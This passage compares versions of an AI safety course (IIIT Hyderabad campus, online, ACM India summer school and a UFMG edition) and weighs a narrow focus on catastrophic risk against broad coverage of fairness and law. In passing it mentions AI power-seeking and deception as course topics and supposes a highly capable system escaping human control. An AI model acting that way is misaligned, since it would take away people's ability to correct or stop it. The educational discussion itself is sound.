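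ACM India chose a different theme the next year. Sustainability Lab's *ACM India Summer School 2025* (2025) describes a June programme at IIT Gandhinagar on "AI for Social Good", with applications in health care, sustainability and agriculture.

### The version for UFMG

In May 2026, Kumaraguru's group, Precog, had a version of the course online for UFMG, the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. The page lists the first four modules of the campus course but not the fifth, on governance. It gives no dates, workload or assessment, so the UFMG version could be anything from a few lectures to a full course.

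A short course taught in person seems most likely. DCC UFMG announced in *Professor do IIIT-Hyderabad profere palestra no DCC sobre a plataforma Saral AI* that Kumaraguru would speak at the university on Friday 12 June. The talk was about a different project, an open-source tool that turns research papers into videos, posters and podcasts, and the announcement doesn't mention the course, but he was probably in Belo Horizonte around that time. A tight schedule would also explain the missing governance module better than the change of country, since nothing in that module is specific to India.

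The page also links to two mentoring programmes for students, with SPAR's projects for spring 2026 and MATS's research streams for summer 2026. By late May it was probably too late to join either round, but students could still use the lists to see what beginners in the field work on. SPAR is part-time and remote, so someone in Brazil could apply for a later round without moving.

### Narrow or broad

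The four versions differ most in whom they are for and how much they try to cover.

| | Campus course | Online course | Summer school | UFMG version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | IIIT Hyderabad students, from undergraduate to PhD | Anyone | Selected students interested in research | UFMG students |
| Length | One semester, four hours a week | 12 weeks | Two weeks | Unknown |
| Assessment | Quizzes, assignments and a project | Assignments and a supervised exam | Unknown | Unknown |
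| Scope | Mainly catastrophic harm | Catastrophic harm, fairness, privacy, law and uses of AI | Topics close to Kumaraguru's research | Campus course without governance |

The main argument for a narrow course is limited time. Students in Hyderabad have programming assignments and a large project. The online plan has to fit power-seeking and deception into the same two weeks as bias metrics and four legal texts. A student could finish knowing all the terms without being able to do any of the work.

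A broad course can also easily crowd out catastrophic risks. Biased software has already produced victims, lawsuits and statistics, which make good teaching material, while the worst outcomes in AI safety haven't happened. A company can withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate the people it rejected, but there might be no chance to correct the mistake if a highly capable system escaped human control. It is therefore worth training some people to think about that case in particular.

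The case for a broad course starts with the places where AI is already used, such as the courtrooms, hospitals and banks that CeRAI points to. Far more of the 11,880 people who enrolled online will work with systems like those than will ever train a frontier model, so teaching them about fairness for two weeks may prevent more harm than spending that time on deceptive AGI.

Kumaraguru can leave fairness out of the Hyderabad course because his students there can take Sujit Gujar's course on it. Online students may not have that option. None of the ten professional electives on SIT's list is mainly about fairness, so a student there might never have studied it if the online course had left it out.

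Supporters of a narrow course could reply that university courses on fairness are still much easier to find than courses on AI safety, and that two weeks is too short to teach anyone to fix a biased system. But two weeks may be enough for an engineer to learn to notice the problem and ask for help. The disagreement is partly about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe, and partly about whether the typical student will ever take a second course.
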